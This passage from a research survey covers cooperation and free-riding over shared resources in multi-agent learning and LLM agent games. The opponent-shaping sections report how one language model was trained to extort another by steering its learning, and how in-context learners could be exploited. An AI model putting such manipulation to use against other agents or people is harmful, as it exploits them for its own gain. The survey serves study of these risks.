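The agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's score, but the target can't pick while it is out of the game, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

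Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the group, since one agent's score is a poor guide to how the group is doing. Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount. Sustainability is the average time at which agents pick their apples, which falls if they strip the orchard early. Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than sitting out after being hit.

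A learner with an orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve learners sharing an orchard went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, they wandered around picking whatever they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random. This was a tragedy of the commons but not exploitation, because no agent was limiting its harvest in a way that others could take advantage of.

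The recovery began around episode 1,500 because agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. They began to do it even when apples were abundant. This kept several agents out of play at any time, so the trees could regrow. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

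Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and kept a healthy stock of apples there. It collected more than any of the others, who depleted the rest of the orchard. In another experiment, all twelve had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Regions with a single entrance were easy to guard, and the first agent to learn this took most of the harvest for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally fertile, but the others never caught up if one region was richer than the rest. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

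Exclusion therefore preserved the resource and made its users less equal. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam no matter how many others used it, but the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. Once more than five agents went without the beam, each additional agent that gave it up raised the harvest of those still using it and lowered the harvest of the others without it. The agents with the beam clearly gained at the expense of those without it. But they profited more from the others' lack of a beam than from restraint in harvesting, because the agents without the beam were picking as fast as they could.

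### Guilt, envy and free-riders

To study how selfish agents exploit cooperative ones, researchers first need agents that cooperate. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) produced cooperation by making some agents dislike inequality. They used two five-player games, both later used to test contracts. One of them, Harvest, is a version of the orchard in which the beam imposes a fine. The shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, while an apple is worth 1 point.

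In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody cleans the river that waters it. Waste builds up steadily, and above a certain level no apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward directly and takes an agent away from the field, so an agent does best by staying among the apples as long as others clean.

Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula from behavioural economics. An agent i with payoff rᵢ, in a group of N, experiences a reward of

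rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × (total by which others are ahead of it) − β/(N − 1) × (total by which it is ahead of others).

The number α measures envy and β measures guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one fisher lands 30 tons and four land 10 each. With these values, the four each experience a reward of 10 − (5/4) × 20 = −15, and the leader experiences a reward of 30 − (0.05/4) × 80 = 29. In the games, agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, so they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

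Guilt solved the cooperation problem in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total return was high. Envy worked better in Harvest, where even one envious agent among five could keep the orchard from being depleted by fining those who overharvested, though the group lost a large share of its gains to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining idle agents does not make cleaning more attractive.

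Guilty agents are easier to exploit than envious ones. An envious agent fights back, and each hit takes as much reward from the offender as 50 apples give. A guilty agent only restrains itself, so a selfish agent in its group can eat the apples that the guilty agents' cleaning produces and feel no penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". They infer this because guilt sustained cooperation only when the whole group felt it, and they do not report how much a lone defector would gain.

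### Steering another agent's learning

All these agents are naive learners, like the one in Press and Dyson's simulations. An agent that takes the others' learning into account can use opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns as well as for their immediate payoff.

Training a shaper involves one game inside another:

1. The shaper and a naive learner play an episode, for example 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
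2. The learner adjusts its behaviour to earn more, on the assumption that the shaper will go on playing as it just did.
3. They play another episode, and the learner adjusts again. A series of such episodes makes up a trial.
4. After the trial, the shaper adjusts its own behaviour to raise its total reward over all the episodes.

The learner is rewarded for each episode of the inner game, while the shaper is rewarded over the outer game, which spans the learner's whole training. The shaper can therefore benefit from losing points early if this changes how the learner plays later.

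Extortion is one policy a shaper can learn this way, because it leads a naive learner to cooperate fully and leaves the extortioner with most of the gains.

The first method of this kind was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner looks for a policy that does well against the other player's current policy. A LOLA agent looks for one that does well against the policy the other player will have after its next learning step, and accounts for its own influence on that step. Two LOLA agents playing each other learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires knowledge of the other player's policy and learning rule, and looks only a short way ahead.

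M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), from 2022, no longer calculates the other player's learning step. Instead, an outer agent observes how an episode went and chooses the policy that an inner agent will use in the next. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merged the two agents into one, called Shaper, whose memory lasts for the whole trial. This memory lets Shaper respond to what the learner has just done within an episode, as tit-for-tat does, and track how the learner is changing across episodes.

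### What shapers do to naive learners

In Khan and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners each ended at −2 points a round. Against Shaper, a naive learner ended at −2.8 while Shaper averaged −0.1. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses one if they differ. A player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random, but Shaper still won 0.9 points a round from its opponent.

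Khan and colleagues describe the policies Shaper learned as similar to extortion. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper's victims averaged less than the payoff for mutual defection, which never happens to the victim of an extortion strategy. This suggests that Shaper was also profiting from the time a learner takes to unlearn a habit.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, observed this pattern within single trials. Their shapers kept naive learners' defections low at the beginning and exploited the learners towards the end, when little future cooperation was left to protect. Khan and colleagues tested the pattern by stopping the learner's updates after two episodes. Shaper then stopped trying to influence what the learner learned and defected, whether or not the learner had become cooperative. A version of Shaper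 without memory of earlier episodes did not adapt.

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why some earlier methods had trouble finding extortion. Learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and update on all of them together. A shaper's move affects the immediate payoff in only one of those games, but by changing the learner it affects later payoffs in all of them. M-FOS, one of the earlier methods, gives too much weight to the immediate payoff. When they trained a large network with the M-FOS update rule, it just defected. When they corrected the weighting of payoffs, the same network learned to extort.

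### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) investigated whether one language model can do this to another. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. They chose each move by producing a single letter, such as C or D, and were penalized for any other output. The prompt stated the rules, the payoffs and the outcome of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also gave a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the trial began. The shaper could observe the effects of the other model's learning only through these outcomes.

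Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive model updated after every episode, and the shaper updated only after the whole trial. Both used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After training, each pair played 100 more games. In the baseline, two naive models trained against each other.

The researchers used four standard games and one variant. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of the usual 5. In chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1, but if both go straight, each loses 5. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if they hunt stag together, but a player can get 1 to 3 by hunting hare without help. The variant is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

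| Game | Each player in the baseline | Shaper | Naive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, an extortion strategy can earn at most about 3.67 points from a victim who always cooperates, and the shaper came within 0.04 points of that maximum. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the naive model cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. By then the naive model was earning a tenth of what it could have earned by always defecting. It may have failed to discover this because it rarely tried defecting.

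The results in the other two competitive games are just as lopsided. The naive model lost 0.99 a round at matching pennies, so it must have been almost perfectly predictable. In chicken, every baseline pair ended up with one player swerving and the other going straight, and chance decided which. The shaper got the better role every time by refusing to swerve early in training, much like the fisher who commits to 30 tons.

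Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper was winning only because its prompt contained more information. They gave one of two naive models a similar running count, which restarted with each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both models still earned 1. In chicken, the better-informed model averaged 2.60, but its advantage came from the other model's initial habits. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other model's moves, those habits changed and the average fell to 1.00.

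The researchers also trained new shapers against models that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in all three cases. The models that began as the most cooperative earned the least, 0.01 compared with 0.07 for the least cooperative, but this difference is within the margin of error.

In the two cooperative settings, the same technique helped both players. In the stag hunt, nine in ten baseline pairs hunted hare, whereas pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the bonus gave the shaper a reason to prefer mutual cooperation, and the naive model came to cooperate as well. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the other model defects. A shaper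 rewarded this way can therefore be exploited, like the guilty agents in Cleanup.

These are strong effects in a narrow setting. The experiments used one small model, which could not talk to its opponent or reason in words before moving. The researchers tested each shaper only on the model it had trained with, so the scores do not show whether it could exploit a model it had not trained with. They also tuned the shapers' learning settings for each game but kept the naive models' settings close to the defaults.

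A larger model may not be harder to exploit. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) pitted language models against a preset opponent that models another agent's learning, in a game between a seeker and a hider. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. One with 72 billion did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. The comparison is loose because the prompts and computing budgets varied between models.

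### When two shapers meet

Two players with fixed extortion strategies keep each other defecting. Shapers can escape this because they can change their strategies. Against the factor-3 extortioner of the earlier example, a player who switches to full cooperation raises its payoff from 1 to 1.91. When both players are extortioners, each rewards the other for cooperating more, so their attempts to exploit each other push both towards cooperation.

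Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners in a donation game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. The agents learned to extort the naive learners, but switched from extortion to cooperation when they were then trained against each other.

Shapers that met only other shapers remained at mutual defection. Each shaper updates only after a whole trial, so none could watch another learn or see that its own actions might change another agent's behavior. In a mixed population, shapers can increase their payoff by abandoning pure defection because naive learners are present, but the presence of other shapers makes continued extortion unrewarding. The easily exploited agents thus allowed the shapers to cooperate with each other, and mixed groups reached stable cooperation even when every agent started by defecting.

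This also explains when LOLA leads to cooperation. A LOLA agent simulates the other player taking naive learning steps from its current policy. With a few steps, the simulated opponent is still much like the real one, which is another LOLA agent and resists exploitation. With many steps, the simulated opponent becomes a compliant naive learner. Both agents then learn to extort a naive learner, but neither is facing one, so both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that a LOLA policy trained with 20 steps extorted a real naive learner.

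In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result without separate classes of shapers and naive learners. They trained agents that remember the whole match, playing half their matches against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out during the match and adapt. Such an agent is a naive learner within each match, even though its network changes only afterwards.

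The researchers checked each step separately. A new agent that trained only against a frozen copy of such an adaptive player learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they came to cooperate. Agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them at the outset whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies. Today's language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so an opponent could in principle extort them without any retraining. Weis and colleagues point out this parallel, but tested only small networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

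In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the training process find the learning rule as well. An agent using the resulting rule, DUOS, sees only its own payoffs and the moves in the game. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, and the highest score when playing against itself. The self-play result is weaker evidence about selfish agents, because when two copies played each other in training, each received credit for the average of both payoffs. Lee and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit the rule and added them to its training, since a rule that does well on average may still be vulnerable to a dedicated exploiter.

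Mutual shaping therefore protects against exploitation only when opponents can shape each other and their training history includes agents worth exploiting. Even then, the outcome depends on which shapers are paired. Khan and colleagues paired shapers that had trained only on naive learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid. Two copies of Shaper earned about 16.5 each per episode, while Shaper and M-FOS earned only 7.3 and 5.1 when paired with each other.

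### From payoff tables to orchards

The results change considerably in environments such as an orchard game, where cooperation takes hundreds of small decisions about where to walk and which apples to leave, rather than the single move it takes in a payoff table. A learner must acquire the skills to make these decisions before anyone can steer how it uses them.

In Khan and colleagues' grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Early in a trial, Shaper took nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left its partner with mostly cooperate coins, so the partner's first rewarding encounters were cooperative and it learned to seek more of them. Shaper ended with 22.4 points per episode and its partner with 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners.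 The partner thus earned almost four times as much as it would have with another naive learner, whereas in the simple game Shaper had pushed its partner's score below that of mutual defection. When M-FOS took Shaper's place, the partner earned more than M-FOS did, 23.9 points to 15.5.

A second grid environment, CoinGame, seems to show the opposite, but the losses of Shaper's partner there may reflect little more than a difference in skill. Two players collect coins of two colours, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Shaper scored 4.6 per episode and its partner −3.4. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced shaper could grab the coins before a beginner reached them, so the beginner hardly had a chance to learn. A method with no memory did at least as well as Shaper. They conclude that CoinGame is a poor test of shaping.

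The closest test on a shared resource is CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup that Meulemans and colleagues built. Their shapers got naive partners to clean more and use the beam less, which left the river cleaner and the field fuller. The shapers also ended much of the fighting, and the naive partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained with older methods, even though they did an unfair share of the work. When two shapers played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly. Naive partners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so the researchers had to handle them differently than in the simpler game.

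Resource dilemmas usually involve more than two agents. In a group of five, a learner responds to all four others, so a single shaper has less influence on what it learns, just as the ceiling on extortion falls when a group grows. Some methods work in larger groups. Advantage Alignment, described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), can handle more than two agents that each see only part of the environment. It makes an agent more inclined to help others when its own recent results have been better than expected, and to hurt them when they have been worse. Richer games remain difficult. The method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), which influences what other agents believe, improved behaviour in controlled games but was sensitive to tuning in games where players have hidden roles.

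The simulated orchard also resets at the end of every episode, so a shaper can ruin it hundreds of times while its partners gradually learn to give way. The fisher on the lake has no resets, so the same strategy works there only if the other four give way in the first month.

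## How free-riding spreads through groups of language models

The shapers in the previous section learned to exploit a partner through long training. A cooperative norm can also fail without any agent planning it. This happens when agents that take more do better than those around them, and the others copy them or give up their own restraint.

### How a norm loses its followers

A common-pool game used by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, shows how this works. Players harvest a stock for 20 rounds, and in each round an intensive harvester takes twice as much as a restrained one. If everyone is restrained, they take half the stock and it regrows in full. If everyone harvests intensively, they take all of it and nothing regrows. Their rules give these totals for four players who never change their behaviour:

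| Intensive harvesters | Each of them earns | Each restrained player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4 | (none) |

A lone exploiter raises its own income by 6 and lowers each other player's by 17. The stock shrinks but survives. If a second player starts exploiting, the stock keeps declining. In every mixed group, intensive harvesters earn twice as much as restrained ones, so copying them always looks worthwhile. But a restrained player who copies the lone exploiter cuts its own income from 23 to 12.5. A player who had worked out the consequences would have stayed restrained, like the fishers who do best by making room for an exploiter. Imitation can therefore spread exploitation well past the point where it benefits the players who adopt it.

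Some players abandon a cooperative norm without wanting to exploit anyone. Many people and programs cooperate only while enough others do, so a few free-riders can lead some of them to stop, which then leads more to stop.

Punishment can stop free-riding from spreading if it comes early. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) uses a public goods game in which seven players each receive 20 tokens a round. Contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, so if all seven share one pot, a player who withholds everything gains 15.4 tokens. A punisher pays one token to take three from the offender, so the six contributors can cancel the gain by paying one token each. Each additional free-rider raises the total cost of punishment and leaves fewer contributors to share it. If three players free-ride, the other four must spend 18 tokens a round, or 4.5 each. If six do, the last contributor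 would need 36 tokens but has only 20 to spend on punishment. Contributors can also free-ride on punishment itself, saving tokens by leaving it to others.

### Hundreds of strategies in competition

Willis and colleagues studied which kinds of strategy would win if many people used AI assistants and copied whatever worked for others. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for whole strategies instead of single moves. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to request a collective attitude, and the other half used words such as "opportunistic" to request a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 programs in total. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated in each earlier round, but not which ones.

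The programs played the common-pool game, a public goods game in which contributions double, and a collective-risk game. In the collective-risk game, every player gets 2 if at least half contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra 1 either way.

The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they played in random groups, and each user then compared scores with one other user picked at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user copied the other's model and attitude with probability

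1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score)).

This makes imitation quite noisy. The probability of copying another user is 50 per cent when their scores are equal and only 52.5 per cent when the other user is ahead by 0.1. Still, a type that stayed 0.1 ahead of a single rival would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 184 generations, and the simulations ran for 2,000. Rare random changes kept the losing types from disappearing for good.

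| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst total the group could get (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games, and the groups lost most of the possible gains.

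It is less clear that the number of players is the cause. Willis and colleagues doubled contributions at every group size, so a contributed unit returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Members of larger groups therefore also had a weaker private incentive to contribute, and the study did not vary the gain from cooperation separately from group size.

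Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only collective strategies and outscore the rest. But the results barely changed when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out such chance effects. The way strategies react to one another may matter more. Many conditional cooperators will respond to a single defector in a group of four, where it is one of three opponents, but in a group of 64 it is only one of 63.

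The outcome also depended on the model. GPT's selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the large public goods groups and 80 per cent in the large collective-risk groups. In small common-pool groups, Gemini's strategies took over, and the selfish ones were almost as common as the collective ones. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating, and groups made up entirely of them still did well. But in groups of 64, even Gemini's collective strategies reached only half the possible welfare.

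Half of these strategies came from prompts that asked for selfishness, so the study shows how free-riding spreads once some agents do it, but provides little evidence about whether the models would have started it without being asked to. It also assumes that users choose an assistant based only on payoff.

### Who counts as a neighbour

A free-rider may do better than the rest of its group but still do badly compared with players overall. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. The pool must reach 120 units, so each player's fair share is 20. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with some probability.

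They proved that whoever contributes less than the rest of a group earns more than the others in it, unless missing the target makes the catastrophe certain. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent, and five players contribute 20 units each while the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool 2 units short of the target. The sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0 each. If the sixth had also contributed 20, all six would have kept 20. Holding back therefore loses the sixth player nearly 18 units, even though it still earns more than the others.

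Huynh and colleagues measured how five models performed in games against one another, then simulated imitation between them. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, where members of successful groups could also be imitated, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

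This fits the results of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. Huynh and colleagues instead enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. A norm is more likely to succeed if groups are small and agents can see how other groups are doing.

### Norms decided by vote

Real communities also talk about their rules and enforce them. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fishing village that does both. Ten villagers choose how much effort to put into fishing, and each catch is proportional to effort and to the remaining stock. Each villager must eat a fixed amount every round and starves if its balance turns negative. Villagers can punish one another, observe what others earn, and propose and vote on a rule for the next round. They receive no formula linking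 effort to payoff.

In the first simulations, the villagers were simple programs that copied the effort and beliefs of higher earners. The median proposal became the harvest cap. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the fish stock collapsed faster. Altruistic villagers, who fished less, survived longest in a harsh lake where the stock recovered slowly. In a rich lake, mixed groups did best, and altruists sometimes starved because they caught too little.

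The punishment result needs some care because the design allows for a cost to the punisher, but the paper's listed parameters set it to zero. This removes the temptation to let others do the punishing. The parameters also make selfish villagers punish more, although the text describes them as punishing less.

Language models then took over the villagers' decisions. Each villager started with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Villagers read about each other's efforts and earnings instead of copying strategies directly. In the harsh lake, altruistic starts helped the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), while runs with smaller models collapsed early regardless of the starting sentences. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted to the 50-round limit, especially from selfish starts, and Claude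 Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better from selfish starts there, because altruistic villagers could starve. A run ended as soon as one villager starved, so a short run doesn't necessarily mean anyone overfished.

The most useful experiment removed parts of the system, using three of the models:

| What villagers could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither observe others' success nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
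| Observe others' success only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote only | 27.1 rounds |
| Both | About 23 rounds |

Gupta and colleagues don't state the last figure, but it follows from their overall average of 21.0. Seeing who earned the most helped very little without a shared rule and seems to have done some harm with one. From selfish starts, groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that villagers imitate short-term winners, the process shown in the common-pool table above. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o survived only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two.

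### Choosing whether to face sanctions

A group that can punish free-riders still has to attract members. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose at the start of each of 15 rounds between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The prompt gave the agents the rules but no goal. Agents could see what others had done, but their labels changed every round, so nobody could build up a record. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, including those set aside for sanctions, if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

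| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
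| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Free-riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others and more often avoided the group with sanctions. When cooperation failed, agents tended to explain their choices in terms of their own payoff. Contributing less didn't earn the reasoning models much. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, probably because punishment destroyed so many tokens.

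Three of the four cooperative models hardly ever punished anyone, so their cooperation didn't depend on frequent punishment, though the possibility of punishment may have helped. Human players in the experiment this one was based on punished more often than they rewarded.

Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, independently found less cooperation and less norm enforcement among reasoning models across six games. But reasoning models differ from other models in more than how long they think. When o3-mini used more reasoning effort, contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, even as the share of free-riders rose to 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which performed best in Gupta and colleagues' rich lake, is also a reasoning model. Longer reasoning can help an agent see that a lake is running out, but also that contributing leaves it worse off.

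### A reserve that nobody meant to drain

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied overuse among agents whose goals did not include beating one another. Four copies of the same model each ran a household that produced solar power by day and used electricity at night. After using its own supply, each household was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, or 11 for the group. They could draw this from a shared reserve that regrew fastest when half full. The prompt told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others were taking.

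The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. They measured the reserve gap, or how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it regrows fastest. A gap of 1 would mean the reserve was always empty.

| Demand as a share of fastest regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
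| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

When scarcity was greatest, households nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy expensive electricity from the grid, and more than 93 per cent of those purchases came in the second half of the run. Yet the daily shortfall was only 1.8 kilowatt-hours. Each household could have covered its share by cutting about 0.5 of the 3 kilowatt-hours it had marked as flexible.

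To find out whether selfishness explains this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested households would do, and found that it depended on how patient they were. If the households valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, a loss twelve rounds away counted for 54 per cent of a loss today, and they preserved the reserve. At 90 per cent, the same loss counted for 28 per cent and they drained it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. The models' results look like those of the impatient households. The calculation is only a rough guide to what selfish agents would do, because it considered only simple policies that never change during a run. But it shows that self-interest alone need not empty the reserve.

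### Evidence that models cooperate

Other experiments from 2026 found that models cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and every unit they contributed was lost. More neutral wording didn't change this, though most models gave less once the prompt said that only their own cash mattered. These models generally didn't free-ride when they had the chance, unlike those that defected in the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues.

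But the models weren't responding much to the other players either. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five programs that always contributed the maximum, which was enough to reach the target without the model's help. Every model still contributed something. They also kept contributing when their partners never did and the target was out of reach. Agents like these maintain a norm among themselves, but an exploiter could join the group and rely on them to keep contributing.

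*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports cooperation that does respond to others. In one of its two games, each agent chooses a quantity, and larger quantities make every unit less valuable for everyone, as in the pasture formula of the opening section. With the values used, two agents who each maximize their own earnings given the other's choice settle at 5 units each and earn 25 each. If both chose 3.75 units, each would earn 28.1. Gemini agents moved from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds, each responding to the other's concessions. When the researchers made one player take more, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back.

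The agents had considerable help from the prompt published for the bidding game, which explained that everybody would gain from lower bids and told agents to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation. Cooperation weakened as the end approached, and in the final round an agent played its selfish best reply. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down if they could see only the group's total, even though that was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. The households that drained the reserve had even less information about what the others were doing.

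### Self-interest, poor foresight or poor coordination

Self-interest is easiest to identify in games without a shared stock that players could deplete by mistake. A public goods game has no such stock, so o1-mini's low contributions are hard to attribute to poor foresight. Defecting in the last round also suggests self-interest, because an agent that had simply misunderstood the game would have no particular reason to change its behaviour then. Nearly all the selfish strategies in Willis and colleagues' study defect in the last round, as Yao and colleagues' agents did.

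Poor foresight should improve with more thought or experience. At high reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve gap under the greatest scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that it had failed to work out the consequences at lower effort. GPT and Grok showed no clear change. In Gupta and colleagues' rich lake, agents running DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, and claimed that this would keep the lake healthy. Because they proposed this for the whole village, it looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to take advantage of anyone. DeepSeek-R1's agents were proposing 60 per cent effort by round 10, and GPT-4o's by about round 30.

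Agents that understand the problem and care about the group can still fail because they don't know who should do what. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, the best result comes when exactly half the players contribute. Groups made up mostly of collective strategies did worse than evenly mixed ones because too many players contributed. A shared rule helps here, as voting did in Gupta and colleagues' fishing game, although a vote can also correct mistaken beliefs about the fish.

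Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the drained reserve a coordination failure, but they acknowledge that limited planning or a partial understanding of how the reserve regrows could also have caused it. Putting one model in charge of all four households would help to distinguish these explanations. If it still drained the reserve, the cause would be poor foresight, as with the Norwegian participants who overfished stocks that they alone controlled. If it kept the reserve healthy, the problem would come from splitting the decisions among four agents.

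## One agent with extra power over the pool

Users of a shared resource often have unequal rights to it, so anyone who harvests less has to consider who will take what they leave. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the one learner with a beam kept a well-stocked territory to itself while the others stripped the rest. An agent can also have less obvious power, such as choosing its harvest after seeing everyone else's or being allowed to take more than the others.

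### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) tested both powers on undergraduates in anonymous groups of four. Each group shared a fund of $120 and played once. A player could take up to $30 in steps of $3, but every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the taker. The four then split the remaining fund equally. A group earned $120 in total if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the maximum.

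In the basic version, all four chose at the same time. In the boss version, three "workers" chose first, and the boss saw their choices before taking up to the same $30. In the king version, three "peasants" chose first, and the king could then take any amount they had left, including all of it.

Groups with a boss earned a little less than groups of equals. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only eight boss groups and nine groups of equals, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A king reduced group earnings far more than a boss did. In the 19 king groups, each peasant took $16.59 on average, leaving about $70, of which the king took about $48. Taking that much raised the king's own earnings by only about $4 and cost each peasant about $12. King groups earned about $55 on average, not far above the minimum.

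The peasants contributed to this by taking more than players with equal power did. The prospect of a king made people less willing to hold back, even before any king had taken anything.

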